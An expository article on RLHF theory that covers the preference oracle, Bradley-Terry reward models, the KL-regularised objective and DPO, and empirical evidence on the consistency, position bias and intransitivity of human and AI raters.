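# The human preference oracle and the learned reward model in RLHF theory

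## How comparisons become a reward and a reward becomes a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of what it writes. People choose which of two outputs they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any output a numerical score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA among its later users.

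Comparisons are attractive because nobody has to write down what a good answer is. There is no formula for a tactful reply or a clear summary, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are much better at recognising one than at defining it.

Theorists who study RLHF usually start from the idealisation that, for any two outputs, there is a true probability that people prefer the first. This probability can't be observed directly, but it can be sampled by asking a person to choose. In practice, developers also make the stronger assumption that a single score per output accounts for all of these probabilities. When that assumption fails, the model they get depends on how they fit the score and then use it.

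### Prompts, responses and raters

A prompt, x, is the text a user gives the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A response, y, is the whole text the model returns. The model generates it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. The model is therefore a probability distribution over whole responses, π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The RLHF literature calls the language model itself a policy and treats the complete response as its single action.

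The raw data are pairwise comparisons. A rater, who may be a paid contractor or an AI model, reads a prompt with two responses and picks one. The resulting record contains the prompt x, the winner y_w and the loser y_l, but not how much better the winner was. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons over numerical ratings because comparisons were easier for people to give in some tasks and just as useful for learning.

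Ouyang and colleagues used such data to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and their three steps became the standard recipe. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. Supervised training on about 13,000 prompts taught GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output they would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, and the reward model, rather than a person, scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the language model to raise the scores. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

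### From comparisons to a score

To learn a score from choices, one needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers y to y' depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sign ≻ means "beats", and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If their rewards differ by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of preferring the one with the higher reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary.

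The model is much older than machine learning. In *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, Zermelo (1929) wanted to measure the strength of chess players. As Glickman (2013) explains in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, tournament players had not all met each other equally often, so Zermelo looked for the strengths that made the observed results most probable. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Bradley became interested in it through taste tests. In the 1952 version, each item i has a positive "worth" w_i and beats item j with probability w_i / (w_i + w_j). The reward in the formula above is the logarithm of this worth.

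Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, works through a taste test with 372 comparisons among four versions of a product. Tasters chose version 2 over version 1 in 112 of 140 trials, while the fitted worths of the two, 0.52 and 0.11, predict about 116. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but their fitted worths, 0.23 and 0.14, predict that a taster would choose version 3 about 62% of the time. RLHF relies far more heavily on predictions about pairs nobody has compared, since raters see only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs of responses.

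Any increasing function that turns a reward difference into a probability in a symmetric way could replace the logistic curve. The function chosen is called the link function. A model from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927 uses the normal distribution instead. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data almost equally well.

In RLHF the scores come from a neural network rather than a table of worths. Developers often start from the language model as it stands after supervised training, add a layer that outputs one number per response, and adjust the parameters to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimising the logistic loss,

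L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ],

where E is the average over all recorded comparisons. If the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser, the comparison contributes −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the average. If it scores the winner 1 point below, the contribution is 1.31. Training pushes the two scores apart, with a weight equal to the probability that the network gave to the wrong outcome, so comparisons that it already predicts with confidence have little effect.

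Christiano and colleagues showed that this loss works with deep reinforcement learning. Their raters compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds per choice. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough for it to learn the tasks, and about an hour of feedback taught the agent to do a backflip, a behaviour that is hard to write a reward for by hand. Because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better, the team amended the Bradley-Terry formula to assume that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the reward gap.

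### From the score to a policy

Suppose that a reward model is now ready, and write r̂ for its scores. Simply maximising r̂ would drive the language model towards one top-scoring response per prompt. It would also take the model into text unlike anything the raters had compared, where there is little reason to trust the score. (Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were between outputs of the supervised models, not of the models that came out of PPO.) The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model after supervised training:

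maximise over π: E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The KL weight β sets how much the divergence counts against a gain in reward.

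This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r̂(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why the solution is right, call this particular policy π_β and solve the equation for the reward, which gives r̂ = β log(π_β / π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put that into the objective and, for a given prompt, it becomes

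β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the best choice is π = π_β.

In this formula, a large β keeps the trained policy close to the reference policy, while a small β turns a modest difference in reward into near certainty. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often and whose rewards differ by 1. The trained policy favours the better one by about 1.1 to 1 with β = 10, 2.7 to 1 with β = 1, and roughly 22,000 to 1 with β = 0.1. A small β also magnifies the effect of errors in r̂, because they go through the same exponential. (Halpern and colleagues make this point too, but they write β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a larger β means a weaker penalty.) If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the trained policy does too, whatever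 the reward.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. PPO instead approaches the solution by sampling responses from the model, scoring each one as r̂ − β log(π / π_ref), and making small updates that raise the probability of higher-scoring responses. Theorists often use "the RLHF policy" to mean the exact solution, which an actual training run only approximates.

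### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to leave out the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the rearrangement used above,

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x),

which one can read as a recipe for recovering a reward from the policy that is optimal for it. The term with Z(x) looks like a problem, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Substituting what is left into the logistic loss gives

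L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ].

Training needs only the policy, the reference policy, and the recorded comparisons. It raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the reference policy, without a reward model or new samples from the policy.

Dropping Z(x) does no harm in principle, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt imply the same choice probabilities and the same optimal policy. DPO still relies fully on the Bradley-Terry assumption. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. According to Lambert, strong open models trained with DPO did not appear until the autumn of 2023, after the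 discovery that it needed a lower learning rate. The equivalence with RLHF holds between exact solutions, and DPO has its own failures when data are limited.

### Human comparisons beside automatic checks

Comparisons no longer dominate post-training, the stage that follows initial training on web text, as they did in 2022. Lambert's book, in its version of 29 November 2026, treats RLHF as one part of post-training. Another part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the outcome. *What is RLVR?*, by Kyars, lists mathematics, code, formal proofs and tool use as typical sources of such checks. For example, a program can be scored by running its tests, without modeling a rater's preferences.

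Published recipes show a shift from preference comparisons towards rewards that can be checked. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, relied mainly on large-scale training on checkable reasoning problems and added preference reward models in a last mixed stage to refine its answers more generally. In a December 2026 lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) judges that, on balance, reinforcement learning uses more compute than pre-training, with big runs spread over about a million environments in which the model acts as an agent. The share that still goes to human or AI comparisons is hard to estimate because the leading companies do not publish full recipes, but it is presumably much smaller than it was for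 InstructGPT. Comparisons are still used where no check exists, as with tone, style and other qualities that people notice but cannot easily measure.

### The oracle, the latent reward and the learned reward

In this pipeline the phrase "human preferences" can refer to any of three objects, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The *preference oracle* is the assumed true probability P(y ≻ y' | x) that a rater prefers y to y'. Halpern and colleagues define it over a population, as the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers y, so a single probability combines the preferences of people who disagree. In an example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper, which Bradley retells, two judges compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons and the other in 7 of 10. Pooling their choices gives 8 out of 20, a rate that describes neither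 judge. The probability also depends on which population is sampled. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in any broader sense.

The *latent reward*, r*, is a score for each response that is supposed to generate the oracle's probabilities through the Bradley-Terry formula. This score may not exist, although Rafailov and colleagues, like most of the literature, write as if the raters' choices came from a real but hidden score.

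The *learned reward*, r̂, is the score produced by fitting a reward model to a finite set of comparisons, and it is the only one of these objects that a developer has. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) identifies two approximations: RLHF replaces pairwise preferences with a score for each response, and it relies on a model trained on limited data to score responses that the policy has only begun to produce. If r* exists, and the comparisons are plentiful and varied enough for a sufficiently flexible reward model, r̂ approaches r* up to a constant for each prompt. Even if r* does not exist, minimising the loss still produces an r̂, and the language model trains on it.

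## What the preference oracle assumes

The preference oracle appeals to theorists because it seems to assume so little. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, use it to avoid supposing that a reward exists. In their definition, the oracle is a function P that takes a prompt and two responses and returns a number between 0 and 1. A query returns only a label,

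label ~ Bernoulli( P(y ≻ y' | x) ),

which is 1 (y won) with probability P(y ≻ y' | x) and 0 (y' won) otherwise. Every comparison in a dataset is then the flip of a coin whose bias depends on the prompt and the two responses, and each flip is independent of the others.

The definition includes no score, and it allows majority preferences to form a cycle. It still assumes, among other things, that the probability of preferring one response to the other stays fixed for each pair. If raters' standards drift over an afternoon, or shift because of the pair they have just read, labels collected at different times come from different distributions.

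The probabilities that each response in a pair is preferred to the other must also sum to one, so P(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − P(y' ≻ y | x). Ye and colleagues build this rule into the models they fit. The rule does not allow for "about the same", an answer that many rating forms offer, unless the developer drops ties or splits them evenly.

The most demanding assumption is that P depends only on x, y and y'. So P does not change with which response appeared on the left, how the instructions described a good answer, or what other options the rater had.

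Averaging can repair some violations. Suppose a rater picks y 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. A developer who shuffles the order will see y win 70% of the time and y' win 30%, so the two probabilities add up to 1 after all. In general, if f(y, y') is the probability that the rater picks the first response when y comes first and y' second, shuffling produces

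½ [ f(y, y') + 1 − f(y', y) ],

which obeys the rule whatever f is. The repair hides something, though. A rater who always picks the first response comes out at 50%, exactly like one who reads both with care and finds them equally good. Nor does shuffling the data make a trained model symmetric. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that preference models which read the two responses one after the other remain highly sensitive to their order even after training on shuffled pairs.

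### Three meanings of a 70% preference

Suppose that P(y ≻ y' | x) = 0.7. This might reflect one person's inconsistency. Shown the same pair repeatedly, with no memory of earlier answers, the rater picks y seven times in ten. It is natural to conclude that y is probably better by the rater's own standards and that the other three answers are mistakes or passing moods. Collecting more answers, or allowing more time for each, would help confirm which response the rater prefers, and a model that learns to produce y would disappoint nobody.

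The number might instead be a share of a population, as in Halpern and colleagues' definition. Seventy per cent of people prefer y and would say so every time, while the other thirty per cent prefer y' just as firmly. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, write this reading as

P(y ≻ y') = Σ α_i · 1[raters of type i prefer y to y'],

where α_i is the share of type i in the population and the bracket counts as 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not. On this reading no answer is a mistake. More labels pin down the 70% more exactly, but the minority stays the same size, and a model that always produces y gives three users in ten the response they like less. A developer might do better to find out which group a user belongs to.

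The rater might also be a machine. Many developers now use a language model as the judge, and they can read a preference probability off its output probabilities. The 70% then describes a model with particular instructions and settings. With random sampling switched off, the judge can return y on every query and still assign it a probability of only 70%. That figure is evidence about people only if someone has checked the judge against them. Experiments with a simulated "gold" model treat one model's scores as the truth. In *Aligning to Illusions*, for instance, Wu (2026) trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, then graded the responses those models selected with a reward model trained on the original labels. Because the researcher supplies the standard of truth, such experiments can show how a method behaves when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds for human raters.

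A dataset with one label per pair can't distinguish inconsistent people from a divided population, but asking each person the same question twice can. If everyone chooses response A 70% of the time at random, a person's two answers agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If 70% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, each person's two answers always agree. Two different raters agree 58% of the time in both cases, so we can't use agreement between raters, which papers usually report, to determine how much of the disagreement is noise.

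The assumption that the coin flips are independent is also less safe when the population is divided. If one rater from the group that likes short answers labels a hundred pairs, all hundred labels are biased toward short answers. They carry less information about the population than a hundred labels from a hundred people would.

A population can have circular preferences even when none of its members do. In an example that Pásztor and colleagues use, a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. This is the Condorcet paradox, known since the eighteenth century. The oracle that describes these raters collectively has no best response, because each response loses to another more often than it wins.

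### Starting from the data

There is a way to get a preference probability without assuming anything about what goes on in raters' heads. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, begin with the records that a developer collects. Let q(x, y, y') be the probability that a record has prompt x, winner y and loser y'. They define the conditional preference distribution as

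ω(y ≻ y' | x) = q(x, y, y') / ( q(x, y, y') + q(x, y', y) ).

ω is y's share of the wins among the records that compare y with y'. If y wins 7 of every 10 such records, ω is 0.7. The values for y and y' add to 1 because the two fractions have the same denominator. Rescaling that denominator to sum to 1 over all prompts and pairs gives the comparison distribution μ, which describes how often raters see each pair.

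Any process that produces labelled comparisons defines a preference probability ω, whether the raters have utilities, toss coins, or always pick the longer response. Assuming that ω exists therefore assumes very little. The main questions are what ω describes and how far it carries over to other circumstances.

ω has no value for pairs that never come up, and it can change when a developer hires different raters or rewrites the instructions. It also depends on which raters label which pairs. If specialists compare A with B while crowdworkers compare B with C, the two probabilities describe different people's preferences, and an apparent cycle among the responses may come from how raters were assigned. ω is also hard to estimate. As Wu notes, RLHF pipelines typically treat one label per pair as enough, and the observed share of wins is then always 0 or 1. Estimating anything in between requires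 assuming that similar pairs have similar probabilities.

Ye and colleagues' oracle amounts to ω plus the assumption that the same value would hold next week, under a different layout, and for the new pairs that a trained model will generate. Researchers can test much of this assumption.

### How steady human raters are

Raters often disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites agreement rates of 66% for AlpacaFarm and 63% for MT-Bench, two widely used sources of human comparisons. Wu had 50 online participants compare responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, and they agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time. Wu compares this with the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. Agreement by chance would be 50%. If every pair were equally contested, 63% agreement would mean that raters split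 about 75 to 25, and 56% that they split roughly two to one.

Disagreement among raters is not evidence against an oracle, because an oracle can assign a probability of 0.75 to a preference. It does weaken one argument for dropping the Bradley-Terry model. Ye and colleagues note that fitted Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of human choices, and suggest that human preferences may be too complicated for a single score. But if raters split 75 to 25 on a typical pair, even someone who knew the oracle exactly would predict a single label correctly only 75% of the time, so 70% may be close to the best possible accuracy.

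Studies that ask the same person twice are rarer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". A rater who had a favourite in each pair and picked it with 80% probability, independently each time, would also repeat their choice 68% of the time.

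With so few people and comparisons, the 68% could easily be ten points off, and a switch to "about the same" on the second occasion counts as a change. Still, 68% is hardly higher than the agreement between different people in AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench. The tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but much of the apparent disagreement among raters may come from individual raters giving inconsistent answers.

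Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, where people give scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, when the same person scored near-duplicate items twice, the two scores differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is. On three pairs of prompts that the team considered equivalent in meaning, 17% of raters' paired scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

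This evidence bears on the oracle only indirectly. Someone whose use of a 100-point scale wanders may still choose the same response from a pair every time. The more troubling finding is that the inconsistency has a direction. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Errors of this kind don't cancel out when one averages over more people. (Part of the gap could be an artefact, since a person who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.)

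Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on that preference can be defensible. But they worry that similar variability can come from a rater who has no view, or who reacts to wording or position. A coin-flip model represents all of these raters in the same way.

In Wu's main experiment, participants chose between two responses. On four of their 20 trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected, and they had to explain why it was better. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected. This suggests that a rater's written reasons are poor evidence of a settled preference behind the label. It doesn't prove that the original choices were arbitrary,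 because the swap happened after people had chosen, when they could no longer see both responses.

The way a preference question is asked can also affect the answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short stretches of driving in a simple game with a fixed points system. People can judge a stretch by the points it collects or by how close its decisions come to optimal play, and the two standards sometimes favour different stretches. The researchers could push people towards a chosen standard by showing them the relevant calculations or by training them. In some settings, rewording the question was enough to have a significant effect. Comparing chat responses is a different task, but if the wording matters there too, the oracle should take the question as one of its arguments.

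The effect of display order on human raters of text is harder to establish. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers in both orders, and the verdicts differed for 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. However, they deliberately gave the two orders to different people. An oracle with no order effect would produce the same 33% for the hard pairs if its raters split 79 to 21.

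### AI judges repeat themselves but notice the layout

Many AI judges have almost the opposite problem, in that they give the same answer to the same request nearly every time. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small open models gave exactly the same verdict 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. The study rightly treats this self-consistency as separate from agreement with people, since a judge that always picks the longer response would be 100% self-consistent. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that a model repeated its choice of winner in 98.6% of 493 identical requests, yet swapping the order of the two options changed the winner in about 9% of pairs.

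The figure can be much higher than 9%. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, all with the same target length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of their verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout.

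The direction of a judge's position bias could change with where the article was placed. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first, in both orders, for 52% of pairs. When the article came after them, it chose whichever came first for 7% and whichever came last for 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the bias favoured the summary next to the article. Bias also differs between judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is too close to an even split to count as a bias.

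Zarei and colleagues also found a violation of the rule that adding an option shouldn't change how a judge chooses between the existing ones. They added "equal" as a possible answer. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave that answer on only one of 1,200 pairs, but the share of pairs on which its verdict depended on the order of the two original options rose from 53% to 70%.

These summaries were nearly paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality and position had more influence on the verdict. Feng and colleagues measured how much the difficulty of the comparison matters. Their best judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gave conflicting verdicts on 7% of pairs when the answers came from six models of very different ability, and on 25% when all the answers came from one model. The second case is closer to RLHF, where the judge compares several samples from the same policy, so the oracle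 assumption is weakest for the kind of pair that training produces most.

### Cycles in people and machines

An oracle's preferences may contain cycles, which a reward can't reproduce. Recorded labels are poor evidence of such cycles because random labeling can also produce them. Suppose an oracle follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with A beating B 60% of the time, B beating C 60% of the time, and A therefore beating C about 69% of the time. If one rater labels each pair once, the three labels form a cycle in 22% of cases, close to the 25% expected if every label were a coin toss. To find a real cycle, researchers have to ask the same person about the same pairs many times.

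Amos Tversky tested for cyclic preferences in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He designed five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed each chance as a sector of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Tversky expected people to go by the prize when they compared neighbours, and by the chance of winning when they compared the two extremes. From 18 students he selected eight whose choices in a trial session leaned this way, and he showed them every pair 20 times. For most of the eight, the gambles they chose more often in each pair formed the expected cycle.

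Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected that a cycle in the majorities doesn't show a cycle in the mind. A person might have a transitive ranking at every moment but not the same one each time. The result is the Condorcet paradox again, with moments in place of voters. This explanation has testable limits. No ranking of three options can put A over B, B over C *and* C over A; it can satisfy two of these at most. Averaged over all the moments, then,

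P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2.

A cycle in which each option beats the next 60% of the time passes this test, with a sum of 1.8. At 80% the sum is 2.4, and no mixture of transitive rankings can explain it. Regenwetter and colleagues applied such conditions to earlier data and to a new experiment with updated gambles, and found most of the data compatible with a preference that varies but is always transitive.

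Their reply supports the rationality of the person more than it supports the latent reward, because probabilities that pass the test can still form a cycle of majorities, which no fixed score per option can generate. A better defense of the latent reward is that Tversky chose both the gambles and the people to produce cycles. His experiment shows that cycles can happen, but it gives little evidence about how often they happen when raters compare two answers to an ordinary prompt.

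Researchers have counted cycles more often in AI judges, which are cheap to query. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of three language models at a time and averaged each verdict over both display orders. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive verdicts on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, not much less often than coin tosses would. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they ranked.

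Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found cycles in 0.8% to 4.1% of triples when four judges compared summaries for coherence, but between a third and a half of the documents contained at least one cycle. For fluency, the share of documents with a cycle reached two thirds with one judge. Each document had eight summaries, which make 56 triples, so a single odd verdict could be enough to give a document a cycle.

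Much of this seems to come from judges that cannot tell close responses apart. *TrustJudge* (2025) traces most violations of transitivity to ties, as when a judge calls A equal to B and B equal to C but still prefers A to C. Zarei and colleagues looked only at triples in which swapping the order of the responses changed none of the three verdicts, and at most 1.7% of those were cycles. This filter removed more than half of the triples in every setting, and those that remained were presumably easier to judge.

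Feng and colleagues' results make it possible to roughly separate contradictions within a pair of answers from contradictions between pairs. They count how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on six answers (15 pairs, each in both orders) would have to change to give a consistent ranking. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set, the average is 4.1. About 3.75 of that comes from contradictions within pairs, because the judge contradicts itself on a quarter of the 15 pairs when the order changes, and each contradiction requires at least one correction. Contradictions between pairs add very little. For the human raters, the total is 6.5, of which mismatches within pairs explain about 5. The remaining 1.5 is larger than Gemini's remainder, but it need not mean that any single person had circular preferences, because the verdicts came from many people.

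## When an oracle can be written as a reward

A majority cycle rules out a reward, but an oracle without cycles may still not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Several assumptions of increasing strength lie between an unrestricted oracle and Bradley-Terry, and papers that call human preferences too complicated for a reward don't always reject the same assumption.

### From any oracle to Bradley-Terry

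We fix a single prompt and omit x from the formulas. The weakest assumption is that an oracle exists. Under this assumption alone, the probability for one pair of responses doesn't constrain the probability for any other pair.

A theorist can rule out majority cycles by assuming that if y beats y' more than half the time, and y' beats y'' more than half the time, then y beats y'' more than half the time. This assumption restricts only whether each probability is above or below 50%.

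Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts how large the probabilities are. It holds if the responses can be ranked so that, whenever y ranks above y', y does at least as well as y' against every response z, i.e. P(y ≻ z) ≥ P(y' ≻ z). If the ranking is A, B, C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.

Scores come in with the next assumption, which is that some reward r and some increasing link function F, with F(−t) = 1 − F(t), give

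P(y ≻ y') = F( r(y) − r(y') ).

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which F is the logistic function σ. Each of these assumptions implies all the weaker ones. For each assumption except the strongest, the table shows an oracle on three responses that satisfies it but violates the next stronger one.

| Assumption | P(A ≻ B) | P(B ≻ C) | P(A ≻ C) | Why the next assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
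| Any oracle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | The majorities form a cycle |
| No majority cycles | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A does worse against C than B does |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | The reward gap from A to C is the largest, but the probability is no higher |
| Some link function | 0.616 | 0.616 | 0.690 | The logistic function would give 0.719 for A against C |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.692 | (none stronger) |

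Preferences can satisfy strong stochastic transitivity even when no link function applied to reward differences could produce them. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Buyers choose car 1 over car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 over car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 over car 4 every time. If a link function produced these numbers, the reward gap between cars 1 and 2 would have to exceed the gap between cars 3 and 4. Rearranging this inequality shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 would also exceed the gap between cars 2 and 4. Buyers would then choose car 1 over car 3 at least as often as car 2 over car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. The contradiction holds for every link function, even one with flat stretches.

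The buyers in this story sensibly always take the more economical car if the difference in fuel economy is large, and otherwise choose mostly by comfort. A rater who goes by accuracy when one answer is plainly more accurate, and by style when the two are close, would behave the same way. Shah and colleagues prove that some strongly transitive oracles stay a fixed distance from every link model, however many items there are, so more data would not make a link model fit. They also cite a 1997 study of human choices by Ballinger and Wilcox, in which the data "soundly rejected" all the link functions tested but were usually consistent with strong stochastic transitivity.

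### How much a reward leaves out, and why anyone would accept that

An oracle over n responses has n(n−1)/2 free numbers, one per pair. A reward has only n−1, because each response gets one score and the zero point is arbitrary. With a hundred responses that is 4,950 numbers against 99, so a Bradley-Terry oracle has to satisfy 4,851 independent equations. A real population is unlikely to satisfy them all exactly, so it is more useful to ask how far off the model is, and whether the errors matter for what the developer does with the scores, than to ask whether the model is true.

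A reward can be used to predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) describes the alternative, in which every pair has its own parameter. The paper points out that the best estimate for a pair is then the observed share of wins, and that without transitivity there is no basis for predicting a pair that is missing from the data. A neural network that reads both responses can still generalise from similar texts, but this relies on an assumption about text, not on transitivity. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) describes intermediate models, whose table of pairwise parameters has a richer structure than one score per response allows, so they can represent cycles.

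Strong stochastic transitivity is a natural weaker assumption when one doubts the link function. Shah and colleagues show that, with one comparison per pair, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities can shrink at nearly the same rate as under a link model, roughly in proportion to 1/n. If one only rules out cycles, the worst-case error is almost as bad as with no assumption. However, their best estimator has to search through all possible rankings, so a developer could not run it on a large set of responses.

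### The loop condition

There is an exact test for whether an oracle is a Bradley-Terry model. Define the log-odds of a pair as

ℓ(y, y') = log[ P(y ≻ y') / P(y' ≻ y) ].

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds that y is preferred to y' are the difference in rewards, ℓ(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'). These differences add along a path, so ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) = ℓ(A, C). If the path returns to its starting point, the rewards cancel and the log-odds sum to zero.

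The converse also holds. Suppose that the log-odds sum to zero round every loop. Pick any response y₀ and define r(y) = ℓ(y, y₀). The loop from y to y' to y₀ and back to y gives

ℓ(y, y') + ℓ(y', y₀) + ℓ(y₀, y) = 0.

Since ℓ(y₀, y) = −r(y), we get ℓ(y, y') = r(y) − r(y'), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. An oracle whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore a Bradley-Terry model if and only if its log-odds sum to zero around every loop. The proof uses only loops of three, so checking these is enough when every pair has a probability. If raters compare only some pairs, longer loops must be checked too. For example, four responses compared in a ring contain no loop of three.

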